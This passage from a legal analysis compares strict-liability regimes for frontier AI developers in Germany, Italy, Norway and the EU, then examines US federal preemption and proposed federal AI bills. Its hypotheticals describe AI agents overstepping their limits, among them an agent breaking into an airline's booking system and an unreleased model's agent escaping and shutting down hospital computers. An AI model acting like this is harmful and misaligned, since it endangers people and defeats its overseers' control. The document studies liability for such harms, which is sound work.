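German judges refuse to extend these statutes by analogy. In 1908 a storm tore a Zeppelin airship from its moorings near Stuttgart, injuring a spectator. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 1912 that the owner was not strictly liable, because legislators had passed a strict rule for railways but none for airships. Legislators added aircraft in 1922. In 1971 the court's successor refused to apply a statute on gas and electricity lines to a burst water main, and legislators extended the statute to water pipes a few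 years later. Lord Goff recommended roughly this arrangement for England. Its disadvantage is that people injured before legislators act cannot rely on strict liability.

A German court would therefore not hold a frontier developer strictly liable for training a model unless parliament passed a statute, however dangerous the judges thought the activity was. A victim could still sue for carelessness, and German judges have made carelessness easier to establish. In a 1968 case, more than 4,000 chickens died after a vet gave them a contaminated vaccine. The court made the vaccine's manufacturer prove that it had not been careless, because the farmer could not know what had happened inside the factory. A victim of a faulty AI model could ask a court to place the same burden of proof on the developer.

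The German method also lets legislators fit the rule closely to a technology. A car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for deaths and injuries up to a total of €5 million per accident. Parliament set the limit at €10 million for accidents in which the car was driving itself. But the keeper and the keeper's insurer still pay first, not the company that wrote the driving software.

### Italy's general clause

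Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code covers activities that are dangerous by their nature or because of the means used. Anyone who harms another person while carrying on such an activity must pay damages unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid the harm.

The victim still has to prove that the activity was dangerous and that it caused the injury. In the tunnel example, the contractor would have to show that it took every suitable precaution, so if nobody could find out what went wrong, the passer-by would win. Italian judges generally don't accept obeying the safety regulations as enough, and in practice a defendant often has to show that something outside its control caused the accident. Italian lawyers disagree about whether to call this strict liability or presumed fault.

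Italian courts have applied Article 2050 of the Civil Code, which covers dangerous activities, to fireworks, gas cylinders, a drug contaminated with a hepatitis virus and, in 2009, the manufacture and sale of cigarettes. Unlike the American judges in the handgun cases, an Italian judge would have precedents for treating the making or selling of a product as the dangerous activity, and could classify training or supplying a frontier model as dangerous without a new statute.

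If an Italian court heard a claim like Hugging Face's under article 2050, OpenAI would have to prove that it had taken all suitable measures, which would be hard because it restarted its tests after two alarms. Evidence of the restart might weaken a strict liability claim in an American court, but under article 2050 it could only help the victim. A claim for stolen data might also face less of an obstacle in Italy, because until 2018 the country's privacy law expressly applied article 2050 to harm from processing personal data.

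The drawback is that a developer could not know whether article 2050 covered its work until a court ruled on it, and even then other Italian courts would not be strictly bound to follow that ruling.

### Norway's judge-made rule

As Askeland explains in *Basis of Liability for Damage to Property Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Norwegian judges in the late nineteenth century expanded the idea of carelessness to deal with industrial accidents, until it became liability without fault. The Supreme Court recognised the new rule in a 1905 case about a water pipeline. The court traditionally considers whether the risk is constant, typical of the business, and extraordinary, meaning more than the injured person should have to tolerate. It also considers who profits from the activity and who can best spread the cost.

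The rule has limits. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by someone hurt when the seat of a gym's exercise bike broke, reasoning that people face many greater risks in daily life. Law professor Trine-Lise Wilhelmsen relies partly on that judgment to argue that Norwegian courts should require fault when a product damages business property.

Askeland disagrees, and gives the example of a drone whose AI software drops a heavy load on a commercial greenhouse, causing 200,000 kroner of damage. Nobody can reconstruct why the software released the load, so the greenhouse's owner would probably lose if he had to prove fault. Norwegian judges have often treated an unexplained technical failure as a reason for strict liability, and Askeland thinks AI fits that reasoning extremely well. However, this is an argument about what a court should do, and the drone's owner could reply that one falling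 load is closer to a broken bike seat than to an exploding dynamite store, for which the Supreme Court did impose strict liability in 1983.

Askeland accepts that the most important objection is a mismatch with European law. Norway is outside the EU but follows its product liability rules, which cover injuries to people and leave damage to business property to national law. If Norwegian judges applied their own strict liability rule to the drone's manufacturer, the greenhouse owner, who presumably needs the protection less, could win without proving a defect, while a gardener hit by the same load would have to prove one.

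### The European Parliament's 2020 plan

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on them. Parliament cannot formally propose a law, but it can ask the Commission to propose one. It did so on October 20, 2020, when it passed *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament attached a full draft of the law it wanted. The draft was for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which each state has to write into its own law.

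Under article 4 of the draft, the operator of a high-risk AI system would be strictly liable for harm the system caused. The operator could not escape liability by proving that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The only general defence was *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event such as an earthquake, although a victim's own conduct could reduce or eliminate the operator's liability.

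As in Germany, strict liability would apply only to what was on a list. Parliament left the list blank for the Commission to fill in and review at least every six months. The operator of an unlisted system would be liable unless it proved that it had taken proper care, a rule similar to Italy's article 2050. Parliament also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm, which would have softened the main weakness of a list, but it put this request in the resolution and not in the draft law's articles.

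Operators of listed systems would have to carry insurance. To keep premiums affordable, the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain financial losses. If the caps applied to all victims together, an insurer would pay at most €3 million for a single operation of a system.

### What 100 bereaved families would receive

The draft's article 5(2) says that they do. If several people suffer harm from "the same operation of the same high-risk AI-system" and their claims exceed the cap, each payment shrinks in proportion. Suppose the AI system controlling a chemical plant makes one mistake, 100 people die, and each family loses €500,000 in support and funeral costs. Their claims come to €50 million, but together they can collect only €2 million:

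€2 million ÷ 100 = €20,000

Each family would receive 4% of its loss. If only one person had died, the family would have received the full €500,000. The operator would owe the same €2 million whether four people died or 4,000, so once an accident was big enough to reach the cap, the operator would have no financial reason to make it smaller. The American nuclear cap is thousands of times higher.

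Recital 16, in the draft's explanatory introduction, suggests instead that the €2 million cap applies to each person separately. It justifies the low cap on the ground that the law concerns harm to "a single person resulting from a single operation". Under that reading, all 100 families would recover their full losses. But European courts do not let a recital override a clear article, so each family would more likely receive €20,000.

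The families might do better by arguing about what counts as one "operation", which the draft does not define. In the earlier example of the medication app, 100 patients die over 11 months after separate conversations with the same model. Each conversation could be a separate operation with its own cap, whereas the mistake at the chemical plant was a single event.

Parliament expected the losses from some disasters to exceed the caps. Its draft encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds in exceptional cases, but the resolution rejected an EU-level fund paid for with public money. The families could also sue the system's producer if they could prove a defect.

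### Operators and developers

The 2020 draft put liability on operators, and a company that builds a model is not always an operator. A "frontend operator" has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its use. The travel company is the frontend operator in the example of the agent that breaks into an airline's booking system. A "backend operator" continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, as a developer does when it runs a model on its own computers for customers.

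Article 11 then excluded many developers from strict liability. If a backend operator was also the producer, product liability law applied to it instead, so the victim had to prove a defect. The travel company would therefore have been strictly liable, but the developer would not. The ARCH Act, the American model bill, does nearly the reverse, exempting the travel company and making the developer pay.

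The result would have been different if the developer was the only operator, because the draft's strict rule then took priority over product liability. OpenAI was running its own agents in the Hugging Face incident, so it would have been strictly liable for any harm the draft covered, provided the Commission had listed such systems. A developer that only published a model's weights for others to run would not have been an operator.

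The draft compared an operator to a car owner, who controls the risk and is easy for a victim to find. The comparison works well for a delivery robot but less well for a frontier model, because a small business that uses one has little influence over the model's dangerous abilities. The draft partly addressed this by letting an operator that had paid the victim in full recover money from the producer of a defective system.

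### The Commission's fault-based proposal

The Commission did not adopt Parliament's plan. According to Askeland, technology companies warned during a consultation that strict liability would slow innovation. In September 2022, after the consultation, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have left each country's fault rules in place and made them easier to use. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and victims would have benefited from a "presumption of causality".

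The presumption was narrower than its name suggests. Suppose a patient died after a hospital's AI system wrongly sent them home, and the system's developer had skipped a safety check that the law required. The family would first have to prove that the developer had broken the rule, that the breach was likely to have affected the system's answer, and that the answer led to the death. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the answer. Askeland quotes the German law professor Gerhard Wagner, who thought the presumption was "certainly not nothing, but also not much". Askeland thinks it would have changed nothing in Norway, where a victim can prove a causal link by showing that it is probable.

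In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI rules, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May, Parliament's internal market committee voted against it by 32 to 15, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on October 6, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

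The same committee had commissioned a study from the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, which came out in July 2025. Bertolini (2025) considered four options and found that passing the directive unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it. Judges would have had to combine its complicated presumptions with 27 sets of national rules, and would probably have turned to other laws they found easier to use. He considered a specific fault rule for high-risk systems better, but he favored a regulation making one operator strictly liable, whoever controls the system and profits from it. The victim would know whom to sue, and the operator could recover money from others in the supply chain.

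Bertolini's argument is mainly about compensation. The study found no evidence that Europe's product liability rules had made companies spend more on safety, and attributed that spending to safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputations. Weil and other American supporters of strict liability rely much more on the claim that it changes what developers do. The European record doesn't support that claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because product liability requires a defect and few victims have sued successfully.

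### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU did pass a revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces the 1985 directive. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and the new text makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) explains that a manufacturer is also responsible for defects that arise after the sale while it still controls the product, for instance because it failed to supply a security update. Covered harms include psychological injury and lost or corrupted data.

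Victims have to prove a defect, but courts can presume one in some circumstances. In the medication example, a court could presume a defect because the wrong dose is an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use, and could presume causation because an overdose is the kind of harm such a defect typically produces. If the technical evidence were too difficult for the families to obtain or understand, the court could presume either point once they had shown it was likely. The new directive has no cap, so each of the 100 families could recover its full loss under national rules on damages instead of a share of €2 million.

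The directive would help the airline or Hugging Face much less. It gives claims only to individuals, and it excludes property used only for business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

A defect rule can also fail to make the developer liable when a model works as designed. If a terrorist uses a capable biology model to make a weapon, the developer can argue that the model was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. That argument would fail under a rule for dangerous activities, though the developer could still blame the terrorist.

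Developers may also have the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter a great deal for frontier models, because developers often cannot explain the models' behaviour. Member states may drop the defence under certain conditions. Finland's draft law does not include it, while Germany, the Netherlands and at least seven other states are keeping it.

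| Accident | Who would be liable without a defect under the 2020 draft, if the system was listed? | Who is liable for a defect under the revised directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own test agents injure an outsider | The developer | Doubtful, because the developer may not have put a product on the market or into service |
| A company sells an app built on a model that the developer hosts | The app company | The app company and the developer |
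| A business runs its own copy of published weights | The business | The developer, if it supplied the weights commercially |

The directive limits how far national courts can extend strict liability. It generally bars member states from imposing stricter or looser liability on manufacturers for defects than it sets, though it allows liability on other grounds. In 2002, in a Spanish case about an infected blood transfusion, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state could not keep a system of producer liability that was more generous to victims than the 1985 directive but had the same basis. An Italian judge could probably still apply article 2050 to a developer's dangerous tests. If the judge applied it to the sale of a faulty model, the developer would argue that the claim was about a defective product and that the directive therefore barred it.

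Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. By August, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 of the 27 states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. More states have probably finished since, because Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to pass their laws in the autumn. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

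The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after December 8. A model released in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it later.

### Arguments over an EU-wide rule

The incidents of summer 2026 revived the debate. On October 22, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that covers testing and development. Such a law would address the accidents that the revised directive covers least well.

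Supporters also want to avoid differing national laws. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the 2020 resolution and the withdrawn directive, pointed out that Europe has 27 different liability laws. Bertolini expects the differences to grow as countries write their own AI rules, and cites Germany's law on automated driving as an early example. A company selling the same system in Germany and Italy could be liable for an accident in one country but not the other.

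Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, argued that the withdrawn directive would itself have led to fragmented rules, as IPWatchdog reported in *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She was probably right, since the directive left each country's fault rules in place and let countries go further. But fragmentation is a reason to prefer a single regulation, which Parliament had asked for in 2020.

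Opponents of new legislation also say existing law is enough. Virkkunen says the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, can deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of Parliament, argues that the EU already has a full rulebook and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. However, the AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and supply AI. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it, notes that a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone it harmed (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

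The competitiveness argument is harder to assess because nobody has tested it on an AI strict liability law. Strict liability would raise costs for companies that cause harm, and if the law targeted operators, small European businesses using American models could have to pay. But Bertolini argues that unclear rules also discourage companies from building and buying AI, since neither builders nor buyers know who will pay for an accident.

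A new law would also have to explicitly cover frontier models. The AI Act mostly classifies systems as high-risk according to their use, such as in hiring or critical infrastructure, and regulates general-purpose models separately. A strict liability rule that borrowed the Act's high-risk category could miss a hacking agent that is being tested. The European Parliament reports that a 2024 study by its research service recommended that the AI Liability Directive cover general-purpose models.

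The Council may be the biggest obstacle. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October that the Commission had supported the withdrawn directive but that national governments had been very reluctant. Those governments could not agree on a proposal that kept their own fault rules, so a regulation replacing some of those rules with strict liability would be even harder to pass.

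## How federal law displaces state tort claims

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can therefore limit how strict states are with manufacturers, much as the European Union's product liability directive limits its member states. Preemption can defeat a state's strict liability rule for frontier AI, and the outcome sometimes depends on whether a court or a legislature made the rule.

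Preemption takes three forms:

- Express preemption: Congress writes a clause that overrides certain state laws.
- Field preemption: Congress reserves a whole subject, such as nuclear safety, for the federal government.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve.

In each case the developer has to point to a federal law. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a soldier disabled by a bomb on an American base in Afghanistan sued the military contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, a Taliban operative who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal law did not bar the suit, because no statute barred it and the government had not authorised the contractor's lax supervision. An AI developer could not defeat a state claim merely by showing that the president wants the industry to grow.

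### Plutonium in an Oklahoma apartment

Karen Silkwood tested plutonium at a Kerr-McGee nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma. Over three days in November 1974, monitors found plutonium on her body and then in her apartment. She died in an unrelated car accident the following week, and her father sued. The trial judge let the jury consider both strict liability and negligence. The jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

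In 1983, the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety. The next year, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), Kerr-McGee argued that punitive damages for unsafe practices were a way of regulating safety, so Oklahoma could not allow them. The Court disagreed by 5–4. Justice White found that Congress had assumed victims would sue under state law and had given them no federal claim. He acknowledged that damages for negligence or strict liability might push a plant to meet state standards, but thought Congress had been willing to accept that. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, found it inconsistent to bar states from regulating nuclear safety but let a jury punish a plant for falling short of the jury's own idea of safety.

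Field preemption can still reach some tort claims. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), which also concerned a nuclear worker, the Supreme Court asked whether a claim had a direct and substantial effect on safety decisions. A strict liability rule for training frontier models would probably have such an effect, since that is one of its purposes. But Congress has not taken over AI safety as it took over nuclear safety, so developers have little basis for arguing field preemption today. If Congress later did so, the victims' best reply would be that it had left them no other remedy.

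### Clauses that override state "requirements"

In 1996 a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery when a balloon catheter burst inside it. The label warned against using the catheter in arteries like Riegel's, and the doctor had inflated it beyond the stated limit. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, on claims including negligence and strict liability.

In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing on a medical device "any requirement" that differs from or adds to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this clause barred the Riegels' tort claims over a catheter, even though New York's legislature had passed no rule about catheters. Justice Scalia reasoned that tort duties are requirements too. If juries could demand a safer but less effective catheter than the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved,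 they would disrupt the federal scheme as much as a state regulator could.

Whether federal law barred tort claims also depended on the kind of federal review. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for full approval, and the manufacturer then had to follow the approved design almost exactly. In 2005 it gave full approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 because they were substantially equivalent to devices exempt from full approval. The Court had already held that this lighter review did not bar tort claims. If Congress used the same wording for AI, developers would get much more protection from an agency that examined and approved each model than from one that only compared new models with old ones.

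The Court applied *Riegel* to a weedkiller label in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell blamed Roundup for his cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label, and Monsanto could not add such a warning without the agency's permission. The Court ruled 7–2 that Durnell's claim would impose an extra labelling requirement, which federal pesticide law forbids. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that Missouri required only an adequate warning, which the federal statute already required.

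The pesticide clause covers only labels and packaging. The majority noted that a state could still ban a pesticide altogether. The clause should not affect a farmer's suit against a crop sprayer for drift, like the one the Langans brought in Washington, because such a suit does not ask anyone to change a label.

### Clauses that override "a law or regulation"

In July 1995, Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the motor's manufacturer for not fitting a propeller guard. The Federal Boat Safety Act bars states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that sets a boat safety standard different from the federal one.

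In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. Justice Stevens thought that "a law" suggested a particular enactment, not the general body of common law, and that Congress would not have needed to add "regulation" if "law" covered everything. He also thought Congress could sensibly spare tort claims because they compensate accident victims, which most regulations do not. Hendricks (2005), in *Preemption of Common Law Claims and the Prospects for FIFRA*, credits the decision with halting a drift towards presuming that federal safety rules displace tort claims. But Stevens had no general objection to preempting tort claims. As FindLaw points out, he agreed in *Riegel* that common-law judgments can be "requirements", so the two cases differ largely in the words Congress chose.

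Congress has also used broader wording for trucking and airlines. In *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014), a customer sued an airline for damages after it expelled him from its frequent-flyer programme. The Court held that the statutory phrase "other provision having the force and effect of law" included common-law rules.

These distinctions could decide which route works for AI. Suppose one state's highest court rules that developing frontier models is abnormally dangerous, and another state's legislature passes a statute to the same effect. If Congress then overrides state laws on AI development, the result may depend on its wording:

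| What the federal clause overrides | Strict liability made by a court | Strict liability enacted by a legislature | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Requirements" | At risk | At risk | *Riegel*, *Durnell* |
| "A law or regulation" | Probably survives | At risk | *Sprietsma* |
| "Law, regulation, or other provision having the force and effect of law" | At risk | At risk | *Ginsberg* |

A state rule at risk may still survive, because the clause overrides only rules on the subject it covers. The boat clause, for example, covers only safety standards and equipment requirements. A statute that made motor manufacturers pay for every propeller injury would arguably be neither, since they could go on selling the same motors.

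The ARCH Act, the model state bill, combines the two routes because the legislature declares, in section 5(a), that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous under the common law. If Congress overrode state measures described as "a law or regulation", victims would argue that their claim survives because it is a common-law claim, and developers would reply that the declaration is itself a law. The developers would probably have the better argument, since the declaration spares victims from having to satisfy the usual six-factor test. Victims should therefore also ask the judge to apply that test without the declaration. Section 8(a) allows this because it preserves common-law claims.

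### Does strict liability require anything?

Even the word "requirement" may not cover every kind of strict liability. The Riegels' claims faulted the way Medtronic had designed, made and labelled the catheter. A victim of an abnormally dangerous activity does not have to fault the way the defendant carried it out. An AI developer held liable on that basis could go on training models exactly as before, provided it paid for the harm.

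Two decisions give this argument some support. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers sued over a weedkiller that had damaged their crops. The Court said that a requirement is a rule a company must obey, and that a jury verdict does not qualify if it merely gives the company a reason to change its behaviour. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court threw out a $21 million award to a woman severely injured by a generic painkiller. Her claim was called strict liability under state law, but that law still imposed a duty to make the drug safer, and federal law barred the manufacturer from changing the drug or its label. The justices left open whether a state's true absolute liability rule, under which a company pays without breaching any duty, would create the same conflict.

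Developers would answer that strict liability is meant to change behaviour. Weil and other supporters defend it on that ground, and the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Silkwood* that damages can have a regulatory effect. The Court has not resolved the point, so a state should not count on winning it. Congress could avoid the argument by overriding state "liability" instead of state "requirements".

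### Savings clauses

Supporters of state tort law often ask Congress for a savings clause, a provision that preserves stated kinds of state law. Alexis Geier's case shows why that may not be enough. Her 1987 Honda hit a tree in Washington, D.C., and she sued because the car had no airbag. Federal law at the time required automatic protection, such as airbags or automatic belts, in only some new cars. Under the statute's savings clause, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

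In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the savings clause protected Geier's claim from express preemption but did not rule out conflict preemption. She lost 5–4 because a tort duty to put an airbag in every car would have obstructed the Transportation Department's plan. The department had deliberately chosen to introduce automatic protection gradually and to allow several kinds, partly so that the public would accept it.

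The Court later limited this reasoning in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), which concerned a minivan passenger who died wearing a lap belt. Federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for her seat, but the Court allowed the suit to proceed because keeping that choice open was not an important federal objective. A developer therefore could not displace a state tort claim merely by showing that a regulator had permitted its conduct.

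A savings clause did preserve the plaintiff's claim in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his parked tractor-trailer. He sued the broker that had hired the trucking company, alleging that the broker should have known about the company's poor safety rating. Federal law overrides many state rules about brokers' services but preserves a state's "safety regulatory authority" over motor vehicles. Both sides agreed that common-law duties are part of that authority, and the Court unanimously held that the exception covered Montgomery's claim. But the exception limits only the preemption provision in the same statute, so it would not necessarily have saved a claim like Geier's.

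The wording of a savings clause also matters to the choice between extension by courts and enactment by legislatures. A clause that preserves only "common law" claims, like the one in *Geier*, might not protect a strict liability rule enacted by a legislature. The Federal Boat Safety Act preserves liability "at common law or under State law", which covers both court-made and enacted rules.

### If a federal agency tests or approves a model

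Developers could argue that state tort law conflicts with federal law even if Congress wrote no preemption clause. Suppose a federal agency tests a model and lets the developer release it, and the model's agents then shut down an airline's booking system. The developer might argue that a state cannot make it pay for releasing a model the agency had judged safe enough to release.

Federal approval alone does not usually displace state tort claims. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, and Congress had written no express preemption clause for prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Levine could keep her damages, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA and there was no clear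 evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. An AI developer that could still add safeguards after a federal test would be in much the same position.

The argument would be stronger if Congress required federal approval before release and the developer could not change the approved model without permission. The developer would then resemble the generic drug maker in *Bartlett*, at least if the victim claimed that the model should have been built differently. If the claim were instead for activity-based strict liability, the developer would have to rely on the obstacle argument. It might contend, for example, that Congress wanted hospitals to get a model quickly and that liability would delay it. Kerr-McGee made a similar argument in *Silkwood*, based on the federal policy of promoting nuclear power. The Court rejected it because Congress had not wanted to promote nuclear power at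 the expense of adequate remedies for victims.

Federal testing without federal approval would help a developer even less. The Coast Guard had an advisory group study propeller guards for 18 months and decided in 1990 not to require them. The manufacturer in *Sprietsma* argued that this decision barred the suit, but the Supreme Court held that the decision left the law unchanged. A federal agency that tested a model and decided not to impose rules would probably leave state law unchanged too.

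The federal government's position can influence judges, but they do not always follow it. Its lawyers supported Sprietsma's husband. They argued for preemption in three cases the Court decided in 2026, *Hencely*, *Montgomery* and *Durnell*, and succeeded only in *Durnell*, where the statute's preemption clause clearly covered warnings on labels.

### Arbitration clauses

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 already limits what states can do for some victims of AI. It requires courts to enforce agreements to take disputes to a private arbitrator, except on grounds that could invalidate any contract, such as fraud. A state cannot single out arbitration clauses for worse treatment.

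In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), families sued West Virginia nursing homes over patients' deaths. The state's highest court refused to enforce arbitration clauses signed before the alleged negligence, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act preempted that rule. A state AI statute that cancelled arbitration clauses for injury claims, as the ARCH Act would, is likely to fail for the same reason. State courts could not avoid the problem by creating the rule themselves. The *Marmet* rule was judge-made, and in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017) the Court struck down another judge-made rule, from Kentucky, that made arbitration agreements harder to form. Congress could make an exception, as it did in 2022 for sexual assault and harassment claims.

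Mandatory arbitration mainly affects people who have accepted a company's terms. If patients agreed to arbitrate when they signed up for the medication app, they would probably have to do so unless they could show that the clause was unfair under ordinary contract law. The arbitrator should apply the same state law as a judge, including any strict liability rule. However, arbitration produces no precedent, and the terms often rule out class actions. If most injured users had to arbitrate, state supreme courts would get fewer chances to decide whether AI development is abnormally dangerous.

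The airline in the booking example can go to court because it has signed nothing with the developer. A state attorney general can too, because a user's contract does not bind the attorney general. It is less clear whether the family of a user who died can go to court, because states differ on whether the user's agreement binds the family.

Many apparent strangers will also have accounts with AI companies. In 2024 Disney argued that a man whose wife had died after eating at a restaurant in its Florida resort had to arbitrate, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public outcry. A developer could make the same argument against a hospital patient who was injured in a cyberattack and also used its chatbot, but many judges would doubt that the patient had agreed to arbitrate a claim so unrelated to that use.

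### Reading a preemption clause

These steps, taken in order, determine whether a state strict liability claim survives. The second through fourth steps apply only if Congress wrote a preemption clause.

1. Find the federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises. Without one there is normally no preemption.
2. Check which state laws the clause overrides. "Requirements" can include court-made rules as well as statutes, while "a law or regulation" probably spares the common law.
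3. Check the subject. A clause about labels or safety standards may not reach a rule that only makes a company pay for harm.
4. Read any savings clause. See whether it protects statutes or only common-law claims, and whether it limits every kind of preemption or just the express clause.
5. Look for a conflict. Ask whether the company could obey federal law and still meet its duty under state law, and whether the claim would defeat a deliberate federal choice.
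6. Ask whether Congress has taken over the whole field and, if so, whether it meant to stop victims from collecting damages.
7. If the claim survives, check whether this victim agreed to arbitrate it.

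## Federal preemption proposals and what each would leave standing

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that specifically overrides state liability rules for AI developers. If a state adopted strict liability now, a developer could challenge it only under existing federal laws or the Constitution. Several proposals would change that, and small differences in their wording could mean that a strict liability statute is preempted but a court ruling imposing strict liability is not.

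### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" (quoted in Hung 2026). Supporters later offered five years instead of ten, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

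That vote probably overstates the opposition. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the moratorium failed because of how its drafters fitted it to the special rules for budget bills, and that many senators would accept some kind of ban on state AI laws. By November, Republicans were promoting preemption again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

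On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

An executive order cannot override state tort law on its own, so the task force has to convince a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, for example by burdening interstate commerce too heavily.

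The order may still affect the two routes differently. The ARCH Act, the model state bill, lets a state's attorney general sue developers, which gives the task force an obvious defendant. When a state court adopts strict liability in a private lawsuit, victims enforce the rule, and the Justice Department could probably only file a brief supporting the developer. Legislators also have more reason than judges to worry about losing broadband money.

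In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

### An escaped agent in two states

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model when an agent running on it escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers, and several patients die. In one state, the highest court rules in the families' lawsuit that developing frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. In another, the legislature has already passed a statute making companies that develop frontier models strictly liable for the harm those models cause.

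The 2025 moratorium would almost certainly have blocked the statute, because its exceptions did not protect a state law that imposed civil liability on AI systems but not on comparable technology. It is less clear whether the moratorium would have blocked the court's ruling. In *Sprietsma*, the boat propeller case, the Supreme Court held that the words "a law or regulation" did not cover common-law claims. But the moratorium's drafters had civil liability in mind, so a developer could argue that they meant to stop court-made liability too. The families would answer that the court had applied the same test to AI that it applies to blasting.

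### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors. In return, section 121 would stop states from establishing or enforcing any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. The draft's definition of development covers "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

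According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, states would keep laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The preemption would expire three years after the bill became law.

The court's ruling would probably survive, because "law or regulation" is close to the phrase in *Sprietsma* and the draft also saves common-law remedies. A developer could argue that a "remedy" means the damages a court awards, and that the savings clause does not protect a new ground for awarding them. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* gives product liability claims as an example of what the clause preserves, and product liability is a ground for awarding damages. A court does not have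 to follow a sponsor's FAQ, so the sponsors could make this certain by saving common-law "claims and duties" as well as remedies.

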